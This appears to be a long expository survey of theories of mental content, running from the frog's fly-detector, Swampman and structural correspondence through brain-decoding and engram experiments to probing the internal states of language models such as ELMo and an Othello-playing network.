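Manolo Martínez prefers "fly" as the content of the frog's state, because flies are the natural kind that explains why smallness, darkness, movement and nourishment so often occur together in the frog's surroundings. The table shows when the frog's state would be accurate under each account.

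| What sets off the signal | Small, dark, moving thing | Food | Fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy fly | Right | Right | Right |
| An edible beetle | Right | Right | Wrong |
| A poisonous fly | Right | Wrong | Right |
| A lead pellet | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| An experimenter's hand | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The case in the last row can happen, since frogs with certain kinds of brain damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

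These theorists can agree on every fact about the frog's evolution and still disagree about the content of its signal, because evolution selects a trait for a chain of effects. Neander gives the example of antelopes that evolved a form of haemoglobin that took up more oxygen. This let them live on higher ground, where they found richer grass and became healthier. Each effect contributed to the trait's success, so each could be called its function. The frog's signal likewise succeeded both because it responded to small, dark, moving things and because it led the frog to food. Nicholas Agar includes both in the content, which he describes as "small, dark, moving frog food".

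Paul Pietroski invented an animal, the kimu, to argue against Millikan's theory. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red and that they enjoy. These kimu climb a hill every morning to look at the red sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Evolution favours the brain state only for this reason, so on Millikan's theory it represents the absence of snorf. Yet a kimu with this brain state may never have seen a snorf, and it would run towards a red flag planted in a crowd of snorf.

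The flag case doesn't decide what the kimu's state represents. Many readers will feel that it represents red, but Millikan also expects the kimu to run to the flag, and she counts this as a fatal mistake about snorf. The choice between the two contents depends on what we want content to explain. Neander argues that vision science needs states that represent visible features because, on its mainstream theories, the visual system represents an object's surface before anything that depends on the surface, such as whether the object is edible. Millikan's content better explains why the signal exists and why acting on it usually works.

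Millikan also has to stop the content from becoming too specific. An infected fly or a nearby crow may kill a frog. Past frogs benefited only when the fly was healthy and no crow was near, so perhaps the signal represents "healthy food with no crow about". She answers that the light reaching the frog carries information about food but none about infections or crows. This answer is harder to defend if nearly all flies are healthy, because the sight of a fly is then good evidence of healthy food.

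Philosophers disagree about how much of this problem remains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the leading theories have ample resources to deal with it, but Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports an apparent consensus that no proposal so far is convincing. Both can be right, because each theory gives a definite answer but the answers conflict. Karl Bergman suggests accepting that there is no exact answer for the frog, much as there is no exact number of hairs below which a man is bald. He thinks there are good reasons to expect human beliefs to be more definite.

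Theories that base content on what a state tracks may also rule out some errors that seem possible. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) says that nothing might really have the colours we see, in which case our experience of colour is wrong every time, and in the same way. It is hard to see how a state could come to represent colours by tracking them if there were never any to track.

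### A copy without a history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of himself. This copy, Swampman, would talk to Davidson's friends, and they wouldn't notice any difference. But Swampman has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so on most versions of teleosemantics his internal states have no functions and therefore no content, and he has no beliefs. On these versions, a frog created the same way could catch and eat flies, but it would never be right or wrong about what it was snapping at.

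Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition that Swampman has beliefs may be false. In 1700 it was natural to think that there could be water without H₂O, but this is impossible because water is H₂O. If content is by nature a matter of history, then a Swampman with beliefs is also impossible, even though we can easily imagine one. The comparison shows only that the intuition could be mistaken, because chemists have established what water is made of, while the critics dispute that content depends on history.

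Papineau allows that Swampman might have beliefs, but says that teleosemantics is a theory of what content is in the actual world, where there are no swampmen. Other theorists change the history that content requires. Landau and Keren describe Nicholas Shea's view that a new Swampman would have no settled content at first but could acquire it by interacting with his surroundings and learning from the results. Bence Nanay requires no history and says, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. On this view the swamp frog's signal has content straight away, but it would help the frog both by responding to small, dark things and by leading it to food, so the view doesn't settle which of these the signal represents.

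### Matching structures

Another approach begins with *structural correspondence*, in which the relations among internal states match the relations among the things they stand for. The requirement that a memory trace be an analogue of the event was a version of this idea. Lettvin and colleagues found such a match in the frog, where optic fibres from neighbouring parts of the retina end next to each other in the brain.

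Suppose a much simpler frog has three cells in a row. $A$ responds to an insect on the left, $B$ to one straight ahead and $C$ to one on the right, and each makes the frog snap in that direction. $A$ is linked to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, but $A$ is not linked to $C$, so linked cells correspond to neighbouring directions. When an insect flies from the left and disappears behind a leaf, activity continues along the links from $A$ to $B$ to $C$, and the frog snaps to the right just as the insect comes out.

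In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised an objection that applies here, although his target was Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Take any three objects, such as asteroids $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. Pair $A$ with $X$, $B$ with $Y$ and $C$ with $Z$. Then define a relation $S$ that holds between $X$ and $Y$ and between $Y$ and $Z$, but not between $X$ and $Z$. The links among the cells now match $S$ among the asteroids perfectly. In general, if $f$ pairs each cell with an object, we can define

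$$S(f(x),f(y))\text{ holds exactly when }x\text{ and }y\text{ are linked}.$$

The definition guarantees a match with any set that has the right number of objects. There are $3!=6$ ways to pair three cells with three asteroids, and we can define a suitable relation for each pairing.

We could require a relation that is real independently of the cells, such as being next to one another. This excludes many invented matches, but three asteroids in a row also satisfy the requirement. Even if we consider only the three directions, two of the six pairings preserve the relation. One has $A$ as left and $C$ as right, and the other swaps them.

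Most defenders of structural correspondence therefore require the animal to *use* the match. Drawing on Shea, Williams (2025) divides this requirement in two in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* First, the animal's processing must be sensitive to the relation among the internal states. The shades of different neurons might happen to match something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to those shades. In our frog, activity travels along the links, so the links affect what it does. Second, the frog's success must depend on the match with the thing represented. If we rewired the cells so that $A$ led to $C$ and then to $B$, the frog would snap straight ahead and miss when the insect came out on the right. Rearranging the asteroids would not affect its success. The requirement also excludes the reading with left and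 right swapped, because $A$ makes the frog snap left, which catches insects only when they are on the left.

This answers Newman's objection, but it doesn't settle whether $A$ stands for a *fly* on the left or *food* on the left, because the fly and the food are in the same place. To decide, we need to know what counts as success. Shea looks for the outcomes that explain why the frog's behaviour became established. According to Williams, this excludes "little black flying thing" but allows both "fly" and "nutritious object". The structural theory therefore relies on functions, and the disagreement about how to describe functions applies to it too.

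Robert Cummins argues that a representation's content does not depend on how it is used. If a visitor tries to find her way around London with a map of Paris, London is her target, but the map is still a map of Paris. She goes wrong because the target and the content don't match. This is an attractive account of error, but if structure alone determines what the map represents, then the map also represents anything else with the same structure.

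### Does the state have a job that needs content?

Some philosophers doubt that a cell like the frog's represents anything. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey asks whether a state plays a role in its system that only a representation could play. A gun's firing pin has the function of responding reliably to the trigger and setting off the cartridge, but nobody needs to say that it represents the pulling of the trigger. Ramsey thinks that many of the states scientists call representations do no more than the pin does. The frog's signal seems to be one of them, because it occurs when an insect appears and then makes the frog snap.

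Ramsey accepts that a map-like model can pass his test if a system uses it in place of the thing it models. The three linked cells are better candidates to pass than the single cell, because they guide the frog while the insect is out of sight.

Realists about content can reply that content explains why the snap usually feeds the frog and why it sometimes fails. But we could say the same about the firing pin, which usually fires the gun when someone wants it to and malfunctions when a jolt sets it off. Shea therefore also requires a representational system to produce its outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this requirement, but it barely does if it also closes them when the light changes, and some critics think the requirement is still far too weak.

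### Mathematics and a gloss

Egan accepts that computational theories need content, but only mathematical content. One of her examples is a theory of how people reach for things. The brain represents the position of the hand and the position of the target, and subtracts one from the other to find the movement required. If the hand is at (2, 1) and a cup is at (5, 5), the result is

$$(5,5)-(2,1)=(3,4).$$

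A sailor who knows where his ship and some buried treasure lie relative to his home port can plot a course using the same subtraction that guides a hand to a cup. The theory of the reaching mechanism specifies this calculation and the facts about the surroundings that explain why it gets the hand to the cup.

Egan regards the scientist's added claim that a state represents a hand or a cup as a *gloss*, which helps readers see how the calculation accounts for the ability they wanted to explain. Suppose a visual mechanism on Earth responds to the edges of objects, while an identical mechanism on another planet, where light behaves differently, responds to shadows. A textbook for Earth would describe the states as representing edges, and one for the other planet would describe them as representing shadows. A book for both planets might need a new word, "edgedow". Egan thinks such choices depend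 on what is useful to readers, so she calls it "something of a fool's errand" to look for the single correct content of the frog's signal.

Error is also part of the gloss. If someone takes a shadow for an edge in poor light, the mechanism has performed its usual calculation correctly. We call the result a mistake because we are trying to explain how the person sees objects, and here the calculation didn't help them do that.

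A realist can object that mathematical content is no more secure. The adding machine's physical workings, for instance, did not determine which numbers its states stood for. Egan admits that mathematical content also reflects theorists' interests, namely their wish to describe mechanisms using functions they already understand. A realist could also point out that her theory includes the environmental facts that explain success. Shea uses much the same facts to determine content, so he and Egan disagree partly about whether those facts, taken together, should be called content.

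Egan is also sceptical about the wider programme. Gualtiero Piccinini suggested in *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* that theories like Dretske's and Millikan's had made important progress. Egan replied that none of these theories picks out content as precise as we think mental representations have.

### Minds without content

In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that basic minds, such as a frog's, have any content at all. A frog's signal varies with passing insects, much as a tree's rings vary with its age, but in their view no amount of such variation is enough to represent things as being a certain way. Evolution can explain why the frog responds to flies without making its signal true or false. They think content appears only with language and the social practices that go with it.

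One of their reasons concerns how fine-grained content is. Suppose that flies are the local vicar's favourite insects. Someone could believe that there is a fly in the room without believing that one of the vicar's favourite insects is there. But evolution can't favour catching one over catching the other, since a frog that catches one has caught the other. A teleosemanticist can agree that the frog's signal doesn't distinguish these descriptions and still hold that it is true when there is a fly and false when there is only a pellet. The signal would then have coarser content than a human belief.

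Hutto and Myin can call the frog's snap at the pellet a failed action and deny that anything in the frog was false. This description may be complete for an animal that only reacts to what is in front of it. It is less convincing for an animal that acts on information about something absent, as the frog with three cells does. In the discussion *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, Piccinini makes a similar point about Rodney Brooks's simple robots, which some people take to show intelligence without representations. He argues that even if they do, nothing of great interest follows about the central cases of cognition.

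### Content as the best interpretation

Daniel Dennett takes a position between realists and sceptics, usually known as *interpretivism*. On his view, a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a reasonably rational agent that has them. Some interpretations predict better than others, so the choice between them isn't just a matter of taste. We can predict what a frog will do by supposing that it wants food and takes small moving things to be food, but not by supposing that it takes them to be predators. Where two interpretations predict equally well, though, Dennett doesn't think there is a further fact about which is correct.

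Dennett imagines zookeepers moving a group of frogs on the verge of extinction to a place without flies. The keepers launch food pellets past the frogs, which snap at them and thrive. It seems natural at first to say that the frogs mistake the pellets for flies and, after many generations of selection for catching pellets, that their internal signal now means "pellet". He sees no need for an exact moment when the meaning changed.

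Interpretivism also implies that Swampman has beliefs as soon as he behaves like Davidson, and that two people could have the same beliefs even if one used mental pictures and the other used propositions, as long as their processes compensated for the difference. Critics find this too permissive. A machine that looked up every response in an enormous table could behave just as a person does, but many people would deny that it believed anything. If they are right, what a system believes depends partly on how it produces its behaviour, so an interpreter who only watches from outside can't always tell what it believes.

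## What brain recordings and brain manipulation show

Anderson imagined researchers finding a grid of data on the brain's surface that matched a picture of some object, as an example of brain evidence that could decide between pictures and propositions. A sceptic could question even that observation, but Anderson thought such doubts went too far. He was more worried that the evidence neuroscientists actually had required riskier inferences than behavioural evidence did.

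In 1978 that evidence was mostly about the two halves of the brain. The right hemisphere seemed better at spatial tasks and the left at verbal ones, which some people took as a sign of separate pictorial and verbal codes. Anderson answered that a brain using only propositions could show the same difference. It could store propositions about visible things on the right and propositions about words on the left, or it could merely keep its procedures for spatial tasks on the right. He cited a 1975 experiment in which people compared new faces with ones they had memorised. The right hemisphere did better when the faces were easy to tell apart, and the left when they were hard. People had memorised the faces in the same way for both tasks, so the hemispheres seemed to differ in what they did with a stored face rather than in how they stored it.

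### Decoding what someone imagines

The early visual cortex, at the back of the brain, comes close to the grid that Anderson described. Each neuron there responds to a small patch of the visual field, and neurons with neighbouring patches lie close together. When someone looks at a letter H, the active neurons form a distorted H on the surface of the brain. Kosslyn argues in *Mental Images and the Brain* that this area supports picture-like, or *depictive*, representations during perception. He concludes that if it also plays a functional role in imagery, imagery can't rely only on the kind of representation that underlies language.

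Most tests of this idea use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of brain called voxels. Researchers first tested whether the early visual cortex as a whole became more active when people imagined something. According to *Mental Imagery: Functional Mechanisms and Clinical Applications* (2015), at least 20 studies did this between 1993 and 2010, and slightly more than half found significant activity.

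Decoding looks at the pattern across voxels instead of the total. Suppose that two voxels both have an activity of 2 at rest. When a person sees an H they go to 6 and 2, and when she sees a T they go to 2 and 6. The average is 4 either way, so it can't distinguish the letters, but a simple rule can: guess H if the first voxel is more active, and T if the second is. A real decoder works with hundreds of voxels. A program learns how much weight to give each one from scans in which the experimenter knows what the person saw, and the experimenter then tests it on new scans. (Researchers use the same technique on artificial networks, where they call the decoder a probe.)

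Researchers often train the decoder on scans of people looking at things, then apply it to scans of the same people imagining them. If its accuracy is above chance, the two patterns must be partly alike. Dijkstra (2024), in *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery*, points out that decoding can succeed even when overall activity falls. If imagining an H mostly suppresses the neurons that don't belong to an H, our two voxels might go from 2 and 2 to 2 and 1. The average drops, but the decoder still identifies the H. This could explain some of the earlier disagreement.

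Researchers have decoded imagined gratings, letters, shapes and objects from activity in the early visual cortex. In an experiment described in *Multi-Voxel Decoding and the Topography of Maintained Information During Visual Working Memory*, people memorised pictures of ten common objects, and a decoder could identify which one they were imagining from their visual cortex activity. Thomas Naselaris and colleagues modelled how voxels respond to edges and textures, then used the model to identify which painting a person was imagining.

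Pearson and Kosslyn (2015), in *The heterogeneity of mental representation*, concluded that such evidence ended the imagery debate, but they claim only that people do not *always* rely on propositions and can also use at least one other format, a depictive one. This contradicts the view that all mental representation is propositional, but it allows that much of what people call imagining involves no picture.

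The strongest evidence for their claim came later, from Senden, Emmerling and colleagues (2019). Many decoding results show only that imagining a thing resembles seeing it, and a decoder could succeed by detecting where people direct their attention. *Reconstructing imagined letters from early visual cortex reveals tight topographic correspondence* therefore tested whether the pattern of brain activity preserves a letter's shape. Six people practised imagining the letters H, T, S and C inside a square frame. In the scanner, they heard a pattern of tones indicating which letter to imagine, and imagined it for six seconds while the screen showed only the frame and a dot. The researchers had already used a flickering bar to map which part of the visual field each voxel responded to. They ran that mapping backwards to turn the activity during imagery into images, which showed the letters' shapes.

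Senden and colleagues also produced recognisable letters from single trials, using a small neural network to clean up the activity. This result is weaker evidence about shape because the network had learned to restore noisy versions of the patterns produced by seeing the four letters, so it would tend to turn anything slightly H-like into a clear H. The reconstructions that only reverse the mapping don't have this problem.

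### Is anyone reading the picture?

Even if imagining an H produces an H-shaped pattern in the early visual cortex, a propositional theorist can still say that people store a description of the letter and work out their answers from it, while directing their attention to where its strokes would be. Attention changes activity in the corresponding parts of the cortex, so the pattern would appear even if nothing else in the brain used it. The rival theories in Anderson's proof only had to match people's responses, but this explanation also implies that changing the pattern should not change the answers, which researchers can test.

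Brain damage provides one kind of test. Dijkstra discusses patients who can apparently still form mental images after damage to the early visual cortex. She suggests that their images lack the fine detail that requires this area, but adds that nobody has yet tested this with suitably controlled tasks. In 1992, Martha Farah and colleagues described a patient whose images did seem to change after surgeons removed one of her occipital lobes to treat epilepsy, which left her blind on one side. Before and after the operation, she imagined walking towards objects until they overflowed her mental image. After it, they overflowed sooner from side to side, but not from top to bottom. A picture theory predicts this, because she had lost half the area on which images would be displayed. But Pylyshyn's objection to the scanning experiments applies here too, since she knew that she now saw less on one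 side and may have imagined accordingly.

Experimenters can also briefly disrupt the early visual cortex in healthy people. In 1999 Kosslyn and colleagues applied magnetic pulses over this area before people compared sets of stripes they had memorised. People answered more slowly than after pulses aimed elsewhere, and they were also slower when they could see the stripes. This result is hard to explain if the area plays no part in imagery. But it doesn't show that the brain uses the area as an array, because disrupting any part of a process can slow it down.

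People with *aphantasia* report little or no mental imagery. Cabbai, Racey and colleagues (2024), in *Sensory representations in primary visual cortex are not sufficient for subjective imagery*, played evocative sounds to blindfolded people with and without imagery. When people with aphantasia were asked to imagine what they heard, the researchers could not decode the sounds from their primary visual cortex. When the same people simply listened, the researchers could decode the sounds, even though the listeners reported seeing nothing in their minds. Weber, Christophel and colleagues (2024), in *Working memory signals in early visual cortex*, also found signals of what people were holding in memory in both weak and strong imagers. A decodable pattern is therefore not enough for the experience of an image. This is a problem for the view that the pattern is the mental image itself. It is less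 of a problem for a claim about format, since a representation can be picture-like without the person being aware of it.

People may often imagine things without the kind of detail that requires the early visual cortex. Dijkstra cites an experiment in which people imagined someone walking into a room and knocking a ball off a table. When asked afterwards about details such as the colour of the ball or the person's clothes, most turned out not to have imagined the majority of them. She uses this to explain why studies don't always find activity in the early visual cortex. The finding also bears on the format of mental images. A list of propositions can leave out the colour of a ball, and so can the outlines in Kosslyn and Shwartz's simulation, but an array that records the light from every part of a scene can't.

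The H-shaped pattern may not come from increased firing. An fMRI signal reflects blood flow, and *Spiking the Mind* (Koenig-Robert, Pace and Pearson, 2026) stresses that it follows the signals arriving in an area more closely than the firing of the neurons there, so it can rise while firing falls. Nobody has recorded individual neurons firing in the human early visual cortex during imagery, because surgeons rarely implant electrodes there. The imagery signal probably arrives from higher areas through *feedback* connections, which mostly adjust firing already under way instead of starting it. Koenig-Robert and colleagues therefore suggest that imagining an H quietens neurons that don't fit the H and leaves the rest at their resting rate. In higher areas, imagery seems to make neurons fire. In recordings from epilepsy patients' medial temporal lobes, 88% of the neurons preferred the same thing,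 such as a particular face, whether the patient saw it or imagined it.

If their hypothesis is right, the vehicle is different but still an array, just as an H drawn by shading everything around it is still a picture of an H. The present evidence suggests that people can use the early visual cortex when they imagine fine detail, which counts against the view that imagery is entirely propositional. Decoding alone can't show whether the brain reads the H from its layout, as it would read a picture, because that depends on how later processes use the pattern.

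### What a decoder finds and what a brain uses

J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein make the same point about decoding in general in *Decoding the Brain* (2019). They reject what they call the *decoder's dictum*, the assumption that if researchers can decode some information from a pattern of brain activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They argue that a decoder will use any difference that helps it guess correctly, whether or not the rest of the brain is sensitive to that difference. For example, two voxels might respond differently because of how blood vessels run through them, but downstream neurons receive no information about the blood vessels.

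In 2007, Mark Williams, Sabrina Dang and Nancy Kanwisher had people sort shapes into categories, and found that they could decode the category from both the early visual cortex and a higher area, the lateral occipital cortex. The pattern was stronger on correct trials than on incorrect ones in the lateral occipital cortex, but not in the early visual cortex. So people's answers don't seem to have depended on the category information in the early visual cortex, even though the experimenters could decode it.

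Ritchie and his colleagues think researchers can improve the inference from decoding by connecting what they decode to what people do. In our example with two voxels, seeing an H might produce activities of 6 and 2 on one trial, and 4 and 3 on another. The decoder classifies both patterns as H, but the first lies further from the dividing line. If people also recognise the letter faster on trials like the first, that is some evidence that the brain uses the same difference as the decoder. This evidence isn't conclusive, because paying more attention might make the pattern clearer and the response faster without one causing the other. Researchers have to change the pattern to find out whether it causes behaviour.

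### Switching a memory on

Neuroscientists can now do this in mice with *optogenetics*, a method that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall* (2012), Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues used it to look for the engram of a frightening experience. They altered mice so that any strongly active neuron in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, would make a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the mice's food blocked this, so the researchers could tag the neurons active during a limited period by removing the drug for that time.

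The mice first got used to box A. Then the researchers removed the drug, put the mice in box B and gave them mild foot shocks, tagging the neurons active at the time. They restored the drug and returned the mice to box A, where the mice had never been shocked. When the researchers shone light into the dentate gyrus, the mice froze, as frightened mice do. Freezing rose from a few per cent of the time to roughly 15%, and to roughly 35% in a smaller group that received light on both sides of the brain. It fell again when the light went off.

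The mice in three control groups did not freeze. The first group went through the same steps but received no shock. In the second, the tagged neurons glowed but did not respond to light. In the third, the researchers tagged the neurons that were active in a different, harmless box, then shocked the mice in box B while the drug blocked further tagging. These mice had learned to be afraid, and the light activated their tagged neurons, but they still didn't freeze. So freezing depended on activating the particular neurons that had been active during the shocks.

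The following year, in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, Ramirez, Liu and colleagues tagged the neurons that were active while mice explored box A. The next day they put the mice in box B and shocked them while using light to reactivate the tagged neurons. When the mice returned to box A, they froze, although they had never been shocked there. They froze much less in box C, which was new to them. Mice whose neurons did not respond to light showed no such fear of box A. In a separate test, mice also avoided a compartment if the neurons tagged there had been reactivated during the shocks.

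Both experiments show that activating a small set of neurons is enough to produce the behaviour, as long as the rest of the brain is working. Other experiments show that certain neurons are also needed. In *Selective Erasure of a Fear Memory* (2009), Jin-Hee Han and colleagues killed neurons in the amygdala that had probably taken part in storing a mouse's fear of a tone. The mice lost the fear but could learn it again, and killing a similar number of other neurons had little effect. Such a specific loss is good evidence for a trace, which answers the causal part of Malcolm's scepticism. But Andonovski explains that neuroscientists who speak of engrams claim both that a physical structure in the brain helps to produce recall and that it carries information about the experience. These experiments directly support the causal claim, but they support the claim about information only with further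 argument.

### What the tagged cells stand for

A mouse that freezes in box A after the false-memory experiment seems to have made a mistake. If the tagged neurons represent box A, and the mouse's brain now represents box A as the place where the shocks happened, that representation is false. Hull could have described the mouse more simply. The sight and smell of box A activate certain neurons, which now trigger fear because they were active during the shocks. On that account, nothing in the mouse is false, and the neurons resemble Ramsey's firing pin. The avoidance test makes a single fixed reflex less likely, but a learned fear can lead an animal to freeze in one situation and stay away in another.

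Further manipulation can rule out some contents. Roger Redondo and colleagues (2014), in *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, tagged neurons in the dentate gyrus of male mice during shocks and confirmed that the mice avoided a place where light reactivated those neurons. They then reactivated the same neurons while the mice spent time with females, and afterwards the mice preferred the place where they received the light. The same procedure did not switch the effect of neurons tagged in the amygdala. The dentate gyrus neurons therefore can't simply stand for danger, since they can support fear or attraction. They might stand for the box, its smell or the whole episode.

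What the neurons respond to can also change over time. Sangyoon Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Systems consolidation reorganizes hippocampal engram circuitry*, studied why mice that at first fear only the box where they received shocks come to fear similar boxes weeks later. They found that the connections of the tagged neurons in the hippocampus had reorganised, apparently because of newly born neurons. Preventing new neurons from forming kept the memory precise, and encouraging their formation made it generalise sooner. One could say that the trace used to represent a particular box and now represents a kind of box, or that it still represents the original box, which the mouse now confuses with others. An account on which origin determines content favours the second description, while Langland-Hassan's reusable props fit the first.

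Tagging a neuron doesn't show which of its properties carries the information. In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, Marco Uytiepo and colleagues (2025) used electron microscopes to reconstruct one pathway in the hippocampus about a week after mice had learned something. Neurons that had been active during learning had more terminals that each made contact with several other neurons. But they did not connect preferentially to other neurons that had been active during the same learning. This is not what we would expect if, as is commonly thought, learning stores an association by strengthening the links between neurons that are active together. The study covered only one pathway at one time, and links elsewhere may fit the common view better. Still, anyone who locates a memory's content in the connections among its tagged neurons can't assume that those connections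 have the expected pattern.

More precise instruments would narrow the options further, but we would still need a theory of content. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask what would remain to be explained if scientists could record and change any brain activity as finely as they liked. They cite many authors who argue that we would still be far from understanding how the brain thinks, because we would need to know which algorithm the activity carries out and which parts of the activity serve as representations.

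### How researchers use the word

When neuroscientists say that a group of cells represents a box, they may mean only that the cells respond to it. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023), Luis Favela and Edouard Machery studied how researchers apply the word. They gave 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers from several countries short scenarios about a brain responding to something, and asked how well six descriptions fitted. One used the word "representation", and others included that the activity "carries information" or is "about" the stimulus.

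The three professions gave similar answers, so the disputes over representation don't arise simply because philosophers and scientists use different vocabulary. Researchers in all three seemed unsure which kinds of brain activity count as representations, and they preferred descriptions that mentioned only causes. Favela and Machery consider whether scientists should reform the concept or stop using it.

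A survey can't tell us whether brains contain representations. Uncertainty about a short scenario may also be reasonable, because a description of cells responding to a stimulus leaves out how the rest of the brain uses the response and whether the response could be mistaken, and these facts matter on many theories of content. The results are still a reason to read reports of decoding and engrams cautiously. If many researchers would accept "responds to" as a better description of their findings, then the word "represents" in a paper's title is weak evidence that its experiments tested for anything more.

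## What can be read out of a network's internal states

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network exactly, but they still have to find out what the activations represent. They usually do this by training a *probe*, a decoder for activations instead of brain scans. Like any decoder, a probe may find information that the network never uses. It may also compute the answer itself rather than read it from the activations.

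### Fitting a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a language model's activations distinguish nouns from verbs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this in ELMo, a language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector of activations that depends on the words around it. The method has four steps:

1. Run many sentences through the network and save each word's vector at one layer.
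2. Label each word with the right answer, here one of 45 parts of speech.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the vector, without changing the network's own weights.
4. Test the classifier on new sentences.

The simplest common classifier is a linear probe. If $h$ is a word's vector, the probe calculates

$$\text{probabilities}=\text{softmax}(Ah+b).$$

$A$ has a row of weights for each label, and $b$ has a constant for each label. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the activations plus the constant, as in a unit of a network. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the only labels are noun and verb, with scores of 2 and 1, the probability of noun is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 0.73.

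A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of activations, so if it succeeds, the network has probably already done most of the necessary computation. A non-linear probe is itself a small neural network, with at least one hidden layer between the activations and the scores.

### Memorising the answers

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe labelled the part of speech of 97.2% of words correctly. But a word's vector carries information about which word it is, so the probe could have memorised that "walk" is usually a verb. If the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from them, given enough examples.

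Hewitt and Liang therefore designed a *control task*. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so "walk" might always count as an adverb and "the" as a plural noun. ELMo can't have learned these pairings from English, so a probe has to memorise them. They trained the same kind of probe on the random labels and subtracted its accuracy from the accuracy of the probe trained on the real labels, calling the difference *selectivity*.

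| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding 1,000 hidden units raised the probe's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the random one. The larger probe could have memorised most of the real parts of speech, though these results don't prove that it did. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo.

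Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble natural language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task gives each word a fixed label, so the best strategy is to memorise the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on random labels reflects the probe alone. If the activations make words easy to identify, any probe will find the random labels easier to learn. Selectivity is therefore a useful warning about memorising, but it isn't a clean measure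 of what the network has done.

Each control also guards against only one kind of shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applied probes to activations from successive points in a language model's reasoning to predict whether transplanting those activations would succeed. Activations from earlier points succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. One of its controls therefore assigned random labels to positions instead of words.

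### A board the network never saw

The best-known use of probes is on a network trained to continue games of Othello. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing them on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

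In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D3, C5", without giving it the board or the rules. After one version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. The researchers also trained a version without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it can't simply have memorised whole games.

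A person would keep track of the board to tell whether a move is legal. Occupied squares are easy to work out from the moves, since a disc never leaves its square, but colours are harder because a disc can change colour many times. Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% they had on a network with random weights. Non-linear probes had an error rate of only 1.7% at the best layer.

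*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that these non-linear probes computed the board themselves. The random network's activations also carry information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on them. This partly answers the worry, because training must have made the board much easier to extract, but the probe may still have done the last part of the computation.

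### Black and white, or mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same trained network and changed only the labels for the linear probe. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. The probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

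A simplified case shows why the labels matter. Suppose one activation, $p$, is 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Another, $m$, is 1 when the disc on a certain square is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours".

| Player to move | $p$ | Disc | $m$ | Colour of disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | Mine | 1 | Black |
| Black | 1 | Yours | −1 | White |
| White | −1 | Mine | 1 | White |
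| White | −1 | Yours | −1 | Black |

A linear probe for "mine" only has to read $m$. A linear probe for colour needs a score $w_1p+w_2m+b$ that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two rows with black discs require

$$w_1+w_2+b>0\quad\text{and}\quad -w_1-w_2+b>0,$$

and adding these gives $b>0$. The two rows with white discs give $b<0$ in the same way, so no linear probe can work. A non-linear probe can, because the colour is just $p\times m$. The colour is fully available in both activations together, but someone has to do the multiplication.

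A linear probe can reach about 75% accuracy without distinguishing the colours. The board goes from 60 empty squares to almost none, so about 30 of the 64 are empty on average, or 47%. Someone who identified every empty square and guessed the colours of the others at random would be right about 73% of the time.

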